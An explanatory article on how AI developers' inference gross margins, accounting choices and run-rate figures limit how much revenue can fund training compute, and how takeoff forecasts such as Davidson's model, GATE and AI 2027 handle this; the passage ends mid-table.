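# Inference gross margins and how much AI revenue can pay for training compute

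## How an AI company's revenue turns into money for training

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, earn most of their revenue by running those models for customers. Each use of a model costs money, mainly for chips and for the electricity and buildings needed to run them. The gross margin is the share of revenue left after this cost. A company uses that money to pay for staff, marketing and, if any money remains, the computing power (compute) to train its next models. Investors, lenders or a parent company's other businesses have to cover any shortfall.

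Analysts disagree about how tightly gross margin limits training budgets. Some argue that the cost of running models leaves little for training, while others think the business has become profitable enough to fund it. A third group thinks budgets depend on how much capital a company can raise and which chips it has already ordered, regardless of its current earnings. Forecasts of AI progress depend partly on the answer, since many assume that revenue pays for training, which improves the models and brings in more revenue. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

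### Tokens, serving and training

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or pieces of words. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* explains that many customers pay by the token, while individuals can buy a subscription at a fixed monthly price. Customers who pay by the token bring in more revenue with every request, but subscribers pay the same amount however much they use the model, so the heaviest subscribers can cost more to serve than they pay.

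Serving, or inference, means running a finished model to answer users' requests. The model consists of weights, billions of numbers that a chip has to fetch from memory and multiply with the numbers that represent the user's text. The chip can process the tokens of a question more or less all at once, but it has to write the answer one token at a time because each new token depends on the ones before it. Each step requires fetching from memory again, so writing a token costs more than reading one, as PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) explains.

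Developers spread the expense by batching, in which a chip fetches the weights once and works on many users' requests in the same pass. A chip costs the same to rent by the hour whether its batches are full or half empty, so half-empty batches make each token roughly twice as expensive. Price lists don't show these costs, and PitchBook points out that a developer's price cut may reflect either cheaper serving or a subsidy.

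Training is the process that produces the weights. A developer runs enormous quantities of text through the model, measures the errors in its predictions and adjusts the weights to reduce them, over and over, often for weeks on thousands of chips. The final run is only part of the bill. Researchers also run experiments, many of which lead nowhere, and they and their colleagues use the company's own models to write code and analyse results. Research compute covers all of this: training, experiments and the company's internal use of its models. (Internal use is serving in the mechanical sense, since a finished model answers requests, but no customer pays for it.)

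Serving and training both consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers, so the same chips can do both. A big training run needs thousands of chips with very fast links between them, while a serving job fits on a much smaller group, but a developer can still move a good part of its fleet from one job to the other within a day. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, does this on a schedule. Its engineers describe serving users on all their machines during the busy daytime hours and using some of the machines for research and training at night, in a note reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. Anthropic's share prospectus, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, describes the company's compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split.

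Because serving and research share a fleet of chips that the company pays for in bulk, its accountants have to divide the bill among paying customers, free users and research. How they assign the hours when demand is low changes the apparent cost of serving but not the total bill. Serving looks cheaper if they charge those hours to research, and more expensive if they charge them to serving on the ground that the company keeps the spare capacity for the daytime peak.

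### What each margin leaves out

To illustrate the definitions, an invented company earns revenue of 100 in one year, in arbitrary units. It spends 40 on compute that serves paying customers and 10 on compute that serves free users. Cloud resellers, which are large cloud providers that sell the model to their own customers, keep fees of 10. Research compute costs 60, and staff, offices and all other expenses cost 20. The company's costs total 140, so it loses 40.

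Cost of revenue is the accounting term for what a company spends to deliver its product to paying customers. For an AI company, most of it is the compute used to serve the model. In this example, cost of revenue is 40 out of 100 in revenue, which leaves a gross margin of 60%. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), an analysis from the research group Epoch AI, reports that ordinary software companies typically have gross margins of 60 to 80%. Selling one more copy of an ordinary program costs almost nothing, but every answer from an AI model uses chip time.

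The gross margin depends on how a company accounts for its free plan. It can book the 10 of compute for free users as marketing, since some of them later pay, or include it in cost of revenue, which makes the gross margin 50%. Companies and analysts use both methods. Anthropic keeps free access out of cost of revenue, according to a breakdown in Tom's Hardware, while Sevilla and colleagues count the compute for free and paid users together in their estimate for OpenAI. The Information reports that some startups classify part of their serving costs as marketing, which raises their gross margin but does not change their overall loss.

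OpenAI also internally tracks a narrower figure, its compute margin, which The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly dramatically improved its compute profit margins* describes as the share of revenue left after the server costs of paying users. For the invented company it is 60%, whether or not the accountants include the free plan in cost of revenue. It also omits any staff costs that belong in cost of revenue, such as customer support, though Sevilla and colleagues think these are small compared with compute. Two developers with identical finances could therefore report different margins, one a compute margin of 60% and the other a gross margin of 50%.

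AI companies usually deduct reseller fees after gross profit. The cloud provider bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to the developer, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* explains. Anthropic books these fees as sales and marketing costs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*, so they do not reduce its gross margin. A company chooses its advertising budget, but it owes a reseller's fee on each sale the reseller makes, just as it incurs serving costs. The invented company keeps 60 after serving its customers and 50 after also paying the resellers.

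Some developers also owe a partner a share of all their revenue. OpenAI has such an agreement with Microsoft and reports its revenue before deducting Microsoft's share. Sevilla and colleagues note that a revenue share should in theory count as a cost of revenue under the usual accounting rules, but they leave it out because they see it as a division of profits between two companies, not a cost of running models. That is reasonable for judging whether AI models make money, but less so for estimating what the developer can spend on training, because the developer can't spend the partner's share. If the invented company owed a partner 10, its gross margin would be 50% if the share counted as a cost of revenue and 60% if it didn't, but it would have 10 less for research either way.

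The largest cost outside the gross margin is research. Developers book the cost of making a model under research and development (R&D), which combines research compute with researchers' pay. If 12 of the invented company's 20 for staff and other costs goes to researchers, its R&D comes to 72. *The Anthropic S-1 Is Here!!!*, from OnlyCFO, a newsletter for finance executives, notes that software companies treat their development costs in much the same way, but they could sell what they had built for years, whereas AI developers depend on models only months old. Some R&D is then closer to upkeep, though nobody outside a company can say how much, and perhaps nobody inside can either. To illustrate the effect, OnlyCFO moves half of a developer's R&D into cost of revenue, a proportion it calls arbitrary. The same change would cut the invented company's gross margin from 60% to 24%.

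Operating margin is the share of revenue left after all operating costs, including R&D. The invented company's is minus 40%. Usage varies, and Sevilla and colleagues publish an operating margin that excludes R&D costs. They have to guess how much staff pay belongs to running models, so they assume the same proportion as for compute. By that measure, with 12 of staff pay going to researchers, the invented company's operating margin is plus 32%.

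| Measure | Costs that come off revenue | Invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Compute margin | Compute for paying users (40) | 60% |
| Gross margin, free plan booked as marketing | Compute for paying users (40) | 60% |
| Gross margin, free plan in cost of revenue | Compute for paying and free users (50) | 50% |
| Operating margin without R&D | All costs except research compute and researchers' pay (68) | 32% |
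| Operating margin | All costs (140) | −40% |

### The self-financed share

None of these margins gives directly the amount that revenue can contribute to training. A short piece of bookkeeping does. Over a year the money a company takes in equals the money it pays out. Let R be revenue, C the cost of revenue, T the spending on research compute and O every other cost, which here includes free users, reseller fees and all staff. Let F be outside finance, meaning money from investors, lenders or a parent company. Savings from an earlier funding round count as F in the year the company spends them. Then

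R + F = C + O + T.

The gross margin m is (R − C)/R, so R − C equals mR. Putting that in and solving for T gives

T = mR − O + F.

Research compute equals gross profit, minus other costs, plus outside finance. To see what revenue can pay for without help, set F to zero and divide by R. The result is the self-financed share,

s = m − O/R,

the share of revenue left for research compute after the company has paid every other cost. With it the identity shortens to T = sR + F.

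For the invented company, m is 60% and O is 40 (10 for free users, 10 for resellers, 20 for staff and the rest), so s is 60% − 40% = 20%. Revenue pays for 20 of the 60 in research compute, and outside finance must supply the other 40. The training share of revenue, T/R, is 60%, three times what the company can finance itself. If the accountants move the free plan into cost of revenue, m drops to 50%, O drops to 30, and s stays at 20%. The main reason to compare companies by s is that it stays the same when a cost moves between the gross margin and the lines below it.

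The boundary between O and T affects the self-financed share, s. Researchers' pay is in O here because T covers only compute. An analyst who counts all R&D as spending that revenue has to fund would move 12 from O to T and get a self-financed share of 32% against R&D spending of 72. The need for outside money would still be 40. The calculation goes wrong when an analyst takes s from one definition and training spending from the other.

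Small changes in the gross margin have large effects on s, because the other costs are subtracted from it first. If the invented company's gross margin rises by 10 points to 70%, s rises from 20% to 30%, and the training that revenue can pay for goes up by half. If the margin falls to 40%, revenue pays for no research compute. Below 40%, outside finance has to cover some running costs too. A forecaster who assumes that training budgets grow in proportion to revenue is implicitly choosing values for s and F/R.

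Growth can raise s even when the gross margin stays constant. Sevilla and colleagues observe that sales and marketing costs typically grow more slowly than revenue, and argue that the gross margin is therefore the better guide to long-run profit in a fast-growing company. Suppose the invented company doubles its revenue to 200, its free plan and reseller fees also double, and staff and other costs rise by half, to 30. O is then 70, s is 25%, and revenue pays for 50 of research compute, up from 20. But s stays below the gross margin, because reseller fees grow with sales and a developer that competes for users may well let its free plan or its researchers' pay grow as fast as its revenue.

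The identity counts only cash, but published accounts also include non-cash items. Developers pay part of their staff in shares, which counts as a cost although no cash leaves the company. If 5 of the invented company's staff costs is pay in shares, it needs to raise only 35 in cash. The remaining 5 is still a kind of outside finance, since existing shareholders bear it through a smaller stake. Net losses can be even more misleading. Some investors hold convertible notes, which are loans they can exchange for shares, and these become more valuable when the company's valuation rises. Accounting rules record that increase as a loss for the company, as Hindustan Times explains, so a developer can report an enormous net loss because its valuation rose. O excludes these losses.

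A company that buys chips outright pays for them at once, but its accounts spread the cost over the years of use. The outside funding it raises in the year of purchase can therefore be far greater than its operating loss. The two amounts are closer for a company that rents chips by the month.

Finally, s is an upper limit, because a company may keep some of what remains as profit or save it for a bad year.

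### Run rate and booked revenue

R in these formulas is booked revenue, the amount a company records over a period under accounting rules. News reports more often give run rates, which scale recent revenue up to a full year. Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying usage fees from the last 28 days by 13 (to cover 364 days) and adding 12 times its current monthly subscription fees, according to its prospectus as quoted by OnlyCFO. The Decoder reports that OpenAI uses a similar method.

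A company's run rate matches its revenue for the past year if sales are steady, but exceeds it if sales are growing quickly. Suppose the invented company's revenue of 100 came in over twelve months in which sales grew by 10% each month. Its last month brought in about 13.3, which gives a run rate of 160 when multiplied by twelve. Dividing the year's research compute of 60 by the run rate gives a training share of 37.5%, but the true share for the year was 60%. Using the run rate with the year's serving cost of 40 gives a gross margin of 75%. Both results are wrong because they compare the whole year's costs with sales at the last month's rate, when serving costs were presumably also much higher than at the start of the year.

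A run rate is still useful for judging what a developer could afford next year, if one also annualizes the same month's costs. Using it this way means assuming that customers will keep spending at the same rate, but those who pay by the token can cut their use at any time, and subscribers can cancel. Private companies also choose their own methods for calculating run rates and disclose little about them. Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* describes an internal memo in which OpenAI's chief revenue officer accused Anthropic of overstating its run rate, and observes that opaque methods make such attacks easy.

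### Gross and net recording of reseller sales

The dispute between Anthropic and OpenAI is partly about sales through resellers. When a customer buys $100 worth of a model through a cloud provider, the developer can record the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense (gross recording), or record only the part it keeps as revenue (net recording). Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) reports that Anthropic records its cloud sales gross and that OpenAI records some of its partner sales net.

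The choice depends on who is the principal in the sale and who is the agent. A principal controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the product, while an agent arranges the sale for somebody else. *Reconciling enterprise AI revenue 2025* treats this as a question under ASC 606, the American accounting standard for revenue. Anthropic regards itself as the principal and the clouds as distribution channels, and Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* notes that American rules permit both methods. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and the case they make to the regulator.

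The invented company has so far recorded its reseller sales gross, with revenue of 100 and fees of 10 among its other costs. If it records them net, the fees are left out of both revenue and costs. Revenue falls to 90 and other costs fall to 30, while serving paid users still costs 40. The gross margin falls from 60% to 50/90, or about 56%. The self-financed share, s, rises from 20% to 20/90, or about 22%, and the training share of revenue rises from 60% to 67%. The company still has 20 to put into research compute and still has to raise 40.

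Net revenue can also raise the margin. Suppose a cloud provider runs the model on its own machines, sets its own prices and pays the invented company a royalty of 10. The company has no serving costs on those sales, so its revenue rises from 100 to 110 while its cost of revenue stays at 40. Its gross margin rises from 60% to about 64%, although its own customers cost as much to serve as before. An outsider comparing two developers therefore needs to know who pays for the chips in each arrangement as well as how large the cut is. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI's revenue, but hasn't yet eclipsed it*, found that the cuts vary between partnerships, which makes it hard to convert one company's revenue to the other's basis.

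## The case that forecasts overstate how much training revenue can pay for

Revenue pays for training, and better models bring in more revenue. A forecast that treats each dollar of sales as a dollar for training makes this loop run too fast. This objection rests in large part on 2024 and 2025, when serving costs left developers with thin margins, but it applies in any year when the self-financed share is well below 100%.

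### The argument step by step

1. Revenue is growing very fast, and it is tempting to assume that training budgets can grow as fast. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, put OpenAI's run rate at over $40 billion in August 2026, up from $13 billion a year earlier. Anthropic's revenue went from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025. A forecaster who expects revenue to triple again may simply triple training spending too.

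2. Serving costs rise with usage. Unless it raises prices, a developer has to process many more tokens to triple its sales, and a chip that is busy answering customers cannot train a model at the same time. According to a May 2026 estimate on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to serve them.

3. Free users, resellers and staff take more. Reseller sales can also tie up chips: Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* points out that the developer may have no control over the cloud provider's machines, so it cannot move them to research.

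4. Only the self-financed share of revenue reaches research compute. Outside finance has to pay for everything above that.

5. A forecast that leaves out the self-financed share therefore starts with too large a training budget. In a takeoff model, which simulates how AI capability, revenue and investment feed one another, the error then compounds: the excess training produces too capable a model, which earns too much revenue, which pays for too much training the following year.

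The invented company had revenue of 100 and spent 60 on research compute, of which revenue paid for 20 and investors for 40. Suppose its revenue triples to 300 and it still puts 20% of revenue into research compute. A forecaster who assumes that all revenue goes to training predicts a budget of 300, and one who assumes that the budget grows as fast as revenue predicts 180. But revenue pays for only 60, so if investors still put in 40, the company can spend 100, two thirds more than before.

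The forecast of 180 could still be right if investors put in 120 instead of 40, which they may well do for a company that has just tripled its sales. The argument therefore holds only if outside finance grows more slowly than revenue and the self-financed share does not rise much. When the invented company doubled its revenue, the extra 100 of sales left 30 for research, although its average share had been 20%. Applying that average to the extra sales would have underestimated the budget.

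OpenAI's plans give some support to each side. The company raised its revenue outlook for the next five years by about 27%, as Muppidi and Palazzolo report in *OpenAI Boosts Revenue Forecasts, Predicts $111 Billion More Cash Burn Through 2030*. It also more than doubled the cash it expected to burn through 2030, with $665 billion going on running and training its models. Higher revenue alone would have reduced its need for outside money, but OpenAI planned to spend more and find the difference elsewhere rather than cut training to fit its revenue.

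### Models that start from the whole economy

None of the published models examined here, including the best-known takeoff models, sets training spending equal to revenue or to a fixed share of it. The overstatement argument applies more to how people often talk about AI revenue than to the models' equations, and each model is open to a somewhat different criticism.

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He wrote the report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. His central quantity is effective compute, the amount of computation multiplied by the quality of the algorithms that use it. For the largest training run it is the product of three things:

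effective compute = software quality × computation per dollar × dollars spent on computation.

Davidson calculates spending on the training run by multiplying the world's total spending on compute by the fraction of the world's compute that goes into the run. Total spending on compute rises with world output, which rises as AI automates more work. The formula doesn't include any company's revenue, so there is no serving cost to subtract. The simulation does track the compute available for running AI, because Davidson counts a task as readily automatable by AI only if there are enough chips to run the AI that would do it.

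The overstatement argument therefore does not apply to Davidson's model as he states it, but a related criticism concerns the fraction of the world's compute that goes into the largest training run. In his simplified calculation, which leaves out automation, effective compute grows about fivefold a year at first and about 2.5-fold a year once this fraction can rise no further. The faster early growth requires someone to pay for raising the fraction. If nobody did, the ten-thousandfold increase that he considers most likely to separate the two levels of AI would take ten years instead of eight. The criticism matters most for his fastest scenarios, because takeoffs of under a year depend mainly on a small gap between the two levels and plenty of room to raise spending on the largest run quickly.

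Slides on the same framework, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, come closer to the loop disputed here. In them, better AI automates more tasks, the greater economic impact attracts more investment, and that investment produces better AI. The slides do not mention developers' revenue, but a developer can collect only part of the economic benefit of its models, since customers keep the rest, and can spend only part of that revenue on training. Investors who cared about their returns would look at those smaller amounts.

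Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates an entire economy as AI automates it. An imaginary planner divides the economy's output between consumption and investment in chips, data centres, software and hardware research, and other capital, choosing the path that gives the highest total value of present and future consumption. This choice determines training spending, so the planner can pay for a huge training run before AI has earned anything, as long as the later gains justify it.

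GATE does not model an AI company, so it has no revenue or gross margin. A planner divides compute between training larger models and running more copies of existing ones. The copies do the work that raises output, so the planner counts the output lost when a chip is used for training instead. Serving costs appear as chips taken from other uses, but nobody has to recover them by charging customers. The GATE team says it used a planner to avoid making arbitrary choices about how AI markets work, and left other market structures to later research.

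A critic could say instead that the planner invests more than private companies would, because it counts every benefit to society, while a developer counts only what it can charge for, less the cost of serving. GATE has an optional setting for a "myopic" planner who ignores part of the wider benefit of research and so invests too little. A user could strengthen this setting to imitate a developer with thin margins, but it represents knowledge that spills over to others, and the user has to choose its strength. Another option adds uncertainty about how much compute is needed for automation, which the GATE team expects to reduce investment. Neither option calculates how much money a developer has left after serving its customers.

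### AI 2027's compute forecast

*AI 2027* is a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own AI research. Its compute supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), starts from the supply of chips. It multiplies the world's stock of AI chips by the leading company's share of them and by the share of the company's chips used for training runs. It measures chips in units of Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of 2024. For the training run that starts in April 2026, the company has 14% of a world stock of 38 million and uses 36% of its chips for training, which gives the run about 1.9 million H100s for a year.

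Dean projects revenue and compute costs separately. For revenue, he starts from OpenAI's sales of about $1 billion in 2023 and $4 billion in 2024 and extends the growth, drawing support from the forecasting group FutureSearch's study of how quickly the fastest-growing companies went from $1 billion to $100 billion in sales. He projects compute costs from the number of chips and their falling price. Revenue therefore doesn't set the training budget, and Dean never subtracts serving costs from revenue. He does divide the company's compute between customers and internal work, but he calls that division a best guess.

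Dean does consider revenue when he reasons about who gets the chips. He thinks Anthropic has less compute than OpenAI partly because its lower revenue gives it less access to capital, and he expects Meta to lose share because its AI revenue will lag. He also thinks a run rate of $50 billion at the end of 2026 is consistent with the leading company starting to build its own data centres. In each case revenue helps a company raise money or justify an expansion, but Dean does not calculate how much revenue is left after paying for inference.

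Dean's figures can still be used to calculate how much revenue would go to serving. The table's first three rows are his, with the four quarters of 2027 added together, and the other rows are calculated from them.

| OpenBrain | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4bn | $14bn | $45bn | $140bn |
| Compute spending | $5.4bn | $12.5bn | $30bn | $120bn |
| Share of compute that serves customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 13–20% |
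| Serving cost | $1.8bn | $3.8bn | $8.4bn | $20bn |
| Serving cost as a share of revenue | 45% | 27% | 19% | 14% |
| All other compute as a share of revenue | 90% | 63% | 48% | 71% |

If serving takes 14% of revenue in 2027, the gross margin is about 86%, higher than is typical for ordinary software companies, even with the cost of serving free users included. Dean's second series of compute costs, which rises from $6 billion in 2024 to $100 billion in 2027, implies a 2027 margin of about 88%. Much of the improvement comes from cheaper chips. Dean expects the compute that serves customers to grow about 27-fold between 2024 and 2027, not far behind revenue, while the cost of owning an H100's worth of computing falls from $40,000 to $15,000. He also assumes the company will keep more of its chips for research in 2027 and delay the release of its best models.

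A related criticism of AI 2027 is that it implies a very high margin, 86% in 2027. Serving takes $20 billion of OpenBrain's $120 billion of compute that year, but would take about $62 billion if it had kept its 2024 share of revenue. After compute, OpenBrain has $20 billion, or 14%, of its revenue left for staff, resellers and everything else. The invented company spends 30% of its revenue on those costs, without counting the free plan. If OpenBrain's costs were similar, it would need outside finance even with its high margin. Dean also expects OpenBrain to spend about $90 billion on its own data centres, much of it before they earn anything.

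Critics have usually attacked the revenue figure. *Comments on “AI 2027”* calls the scaling forecasts implausible because their $140 billion of revenue in 2027 is well above OpenAI's own forecast, which does not pass $125 billion until 2029. But Dean's calculation bases the size of training runs on the company's share of the world's chips, so lower revenue would shrink them only if it also reduced that share. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI used roughly 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, above the 9% Dean had assumed for the leading company around that time.

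### Revenue as a sign of capability

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has since used revenue differently, to help estimate when AI will reach a milestone called Automated Coder. This is the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's forecasting model already dated the milestone using the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. An August 2026 update added two methods, one that extrapolates how much AI speeds up engineers' work and one that uses revenue. A participant in a discussion of the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* had earlier suggested that revenue might be a useful signal if AI coding seemed likely to earn more than all software engineers combined.

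In the revenue method, the forecasters relate the leading developer's annualized revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarises performance across many benchmarks. So far revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecasters extend this trend, guess how much revenue a company would have when it reached Automated Coder, and use that figure to estimate the capability level and the date. The method treats revenue as a result of capability and doesn't model revenue paying for compute. The growth of compute comes from separate data series, which one of the forecasters says the group last updated in December 2025.

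The overstatement argument therefore does not apply to this method either, because the model gives a developer the same compute whatever its serving costs. The forecasters acknowledge, though, that the method ignores the share of compute used for serving and the margin on it, both of which affect revenue without changing capability. They say they tried to allow for this when choosing their parameters. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but their median assumption for current growth is five- to sevenfold.

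If a developer doubled its revenue by moving chips from research to customers, without improving its models, a forecast based on revenue would put Automated Coder four to five months too early, which is how long revenue takes to double when it grows five to seven times a year. Moving the chips would also slow the research that leads to the milestone, making the error larger. Competition could cause the opposite error. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog noted that several developers with equally good models could drive down one another's revenue while capability kept rising, so the milestone would arrive earlier than a forecast based on revenue predicted. The forecasters limit these errors by giving the most weight to the speed-up of engineers' work, partly because they are less sure how much revenue would correspond to the milestone.

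### Trend lines and informal estimates

Some forecasts extrapolate from past training spending and don't use revenue. Fortune (2024) reported Epoch AI's projection that a training run would cost $140 billion by 2030, which Jaime Sevilla described as "a naive extrapolation" of historical data. An interactive model from Epoch AI also projects training investment directly and lets users change the projection. Past training spending already excludes serving costs and includes money from investors, so these forecasts don't treat all revenue as available for training. They can still be wrong if outside funding stops growing at its past rate, and Fortune cautioned that training would eventually become too expensive for any company.

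*Slowdown After 2028*, a post on an online forum, applies the same method to training systems, the large groups of connected chips used to train models. A system with 100,000 H100s cost $4–5 billion, and one about two years newer in Abilene, Texas, will cost $22–28 billion, which means the cost multiplied by 2.35 each year. Two more years at that rate would raise the cost to $120–155 billion in 2028. These figures are the costs of building a system, not of using it for a year.

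Another forum post, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, explicitly includes the cost of serving models. It estimates that a developer would pay at least $50 billion a year to use training systems drawing 5 gigawatts, and that its whole compute bill would be $100 billion if serving took half. If resellers, staff and other costs took a fifth of revenue, the developer would need $125 billion in sales to cover all its costs. It could then spend 40% of its revenue on training without outside funding.

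Forecasts can also understate how much training a company's revenue can pay for. The investor Tomasz Tunguz started from OpenAI's commitments to buy $1.15 trillion of infrastructure between 2025 and 2035, guessed that annual spending would reach $173 billion in 2029, and asked how much revenue would support it. He assumed a gross margin of 70% that year and treated all of the spending as cost of revenue. Spending of $173 billion would then be 30% of sales, so OpenAI would need about $577 billion. But any of that compute used for research is not a cost of revenue, and gross profit can pay for it. If costs other than compute took a fifth of revenue, sales of about $216 billion would cover the same compute bill.

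Fivefold revenue growth does not by itself let a developer buy a training system that costs five times as much. The assumption that it does appears most clearly in online discussions about the next generation of training systems. People reason that a developer that expects its revenue to grow from $12 billion this year to $60 billion in eighteen months can replace a $30 billion system with a $150 billion one. They may add that raising the money is a separate problem, but it is most of the problem. With a self-financed share of 20%, sales of $60 billion would leave $12 billion a year for research compute, so lenders, investors or a cloud provider would have to pay for nearly all of the system in advance. The developer could come close to affording a single training run of three or four months on it, because the run would use only about a tenth of the system's cost.

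## The case that serving is profitable enough to pay for training

A company with a higher gross margin can pay for a larger share of its training from its own revenue. Since 2025, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that serving already earns more than it costs. In their view, the companies lose money because they keep choosing to train much larger models, and revenue will catch up once training costs grow more slowly.

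### What Altman and Amodei claim

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters at a dinner in August 2025 that "if we didn't pay for training, we'd be a very profitable company" (Axios, *Sam Altman*, 2025). He added that OpenAI could probably run at a profit and stay ahead if it had to. Brad Lightcap, its chief operating officer, may have been less sure. A forum commenter who posts as 827a quotes a podcast account in which Altman made the same claim at a dinner and looked to Lightcap for confirmation, and Lightcap said they were "pretty close". The account is third-hand, but it fits outside estimates of OpenAI's costs better than Altman's claim does.

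Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Explains OpenAI's Bet On Profitability* quotes a later interview in which the interviewer asked Altman how OpenAI would turn around losses that press reports put at about $120 billion before 2028 or 2029. Altman answered that serving would use a growing share of the company's chips until it "eventually subsumes the training expense". He thought people should worry only if OpenAI had a lot of compute that it couldn't sell at a profit.

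In *AI's Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism*, Kantrowitz (2025) asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, when the company would stop losing money. Amodei said that running the model was "already fairly profitable" and that staff and buildings cost relatively little. The big cost, he said, was training the next model.

Serving is profitable if its gross margin is above zero, and few people now dispute that it is. Evans (2026), an independent technology analyst, thinks it is clear that "inference itself has positive gross margins", although he considers pricing and margins far from settled. To be profitable before training costs, a company also has to cover its staff, marketing and resellers. For revenue to pay for training, the margin has to cover all of these and research compute.

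### The break-even condition

In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei illustrated how large the margin has to be with a hypothetical developer that pays $100 billion a year for compute and splits it evenly between training and serving. Serving brings in $150 billion of revenue, leaving $50 billion after the developer pays for all its compute. Amodei called these numbers stylised and said they described where the industry would be in a year or two.

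To generalise the example, let K be total spending on compute, q the fraction that serves customers and m the gross margin, with serving compute as the only cost of revenue. Serving costs qK, which is also the part of revenue that the margin leaves out, (1 − m)R. So

R = qK / (1 − m).

Revenue covers the whole compute bill when R is at least K, that is, when

q / (1 − m) ≥ 1, or m ≥ 1 − q.

The gross margin has to be at least as large as research's share of compute. In Amodei's example, the margin is two thirds and research takes half of the compute, so q/(1 − m) is 1.5.

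The left-hand side is revenue divided by compute spending, so it doesn't matter whether free users are counted as serving, as long as q and m both include them or both exclude them. The invented company spends 110 on compute and earns 100. If free users are included, q is 50/110 and the margin is 50%. If they are excluded, q is 40/110 and the margin is 60%. The ratio is 0.91 in both cases.

Amodei's example leaves out staff, reseller and other costs. If these took a fifth of revenue, or $30 billion, the developer's profit would fall to $20 billion. The condition would then become 0.8q/(1 − m) ≥ 1.

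| Gross margin | Smallest serving share that covers all compute | Smallest share if other costs take a fifth of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 88% |
| 50% | 50% | 63% |
| 60% | 40% | 50% |
| 67% | 33% | 42% |
| 80% | 20% | 25% |

Amodei's main point was that a developer doesn't fully control q. It orders compute in advance, then demand determines how much of it serves customers, and research gets the rest. If customers use $70 billion of the $100 billion, revenue is $210 billion and the developer makes $110 billion in profit, but research gets only $30 billion of compute. If customers use $30 billion, research gets $70 billion and the developer loses $10 billion. Amodei described the developer as unprofitable whenever demand falls short of the expected $50 billion, but with his numbers it covers the cost of its compute as long as at least a third of that compute serves customers. A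 high profit in any one year may therefore mean that customers used compute the developer had planned for research.

Patel objected that a company expecting fast AI progress would put more than half of its compute into research and forgo the profit. With 70% in research, the developer in Amodei's example loses $10 billion. Amodei replied that returns to training are logarithmic, so each equal gain in quality requires multiplying compute by the same factor. The extra $20 billion would make the model only 1.4 times larger, about 15% of the way to a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. The company might do better to serve more customers or hire engineers.

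He expects the split to settle near the middle, because a company that trained nothing would fall behind and one that served nobody couldn't raise money for next year's chips. That makes an extreme split unlikely but doesn't establish 50%, which he offered as a round number. The exact figure matters because, with a 60% margin, a developer can cover its total compute costs if serving takes 45% of its compute, but not if serving takes 35%.

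OpenAI's split between serving and research compute in 2025 was close to Amodei's, but its gross margin was lower. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that it spent $8.8 billion on serving and $8.3 billion on research compute, with revenue of $13.1 billion. Serving was 51% of the total, so OpenAI needed a gross margin of 49% to break even on compute. Its margin, including the cost of serving free users, was 33%, and revenue covered about 77% of the compute bill.

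Anthropic easily met the condition in the first half of 2026. Its revenue was $16.3 billion, 1.8 times the $8.95 billion it spent on compute of all kinds, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). That ratio was higher than half a year earlier. Since less than a third of the compute served customers, these figures imply a gross margin of around 80%. Anthropic still made an operating loss of $693 million, because its other costs, which Amodei's steady state leaves out, came to about $8 billion.

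The operating loss includes non-cash costs. OnlyCFO (2026) puts Anthropic's share-based pay at $2.2 billion for the half-year and its free cash flow (cash from operations minus spending on equipment) at $3.4 billion. Some of that cash flow may reflect timing, since adding share-based pay back to the operating loss gives only about $1.5 billion. Even on the lower figure, Anthropic's customers paid for all of its research compute in those six months. This is the best evidence so far for Amodei's view, though it comes from one company over half a year of exceptional growth.

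A developer that rents chips by the month can pay for them out of the same month's sales, so it can grow as fast as demand allows. But if last year's revenue has to pay for this year's compute, growth makes the condition harder to meet. A ratio of 1.5 then allows compute to grow by only 50% a year, and Amodei says the industry's compute is growing about threefold a year. To finance threefold growth from the previous year's sales, a developer with half its compute in serving would need a margin of 83%, before other costs.

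### Why a company can lose money while every model pays

A developer pays to train a model before the model earns anything. In the summer of 2025 Amodei gave both Kantrowitz and John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, an example in which each model costs ten times as much to train as the last and earns twice its training cost the following year. He told Kantrowitz the figures were not Anthropic's.

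| Year | Training the next model | Revenue from last year's model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.1bn | none | −$0.1bn |
| 2024 | $1bn | $0.2bn | −$0.8bn |
| 2025 | $10bn | $2bn | −$8bn |

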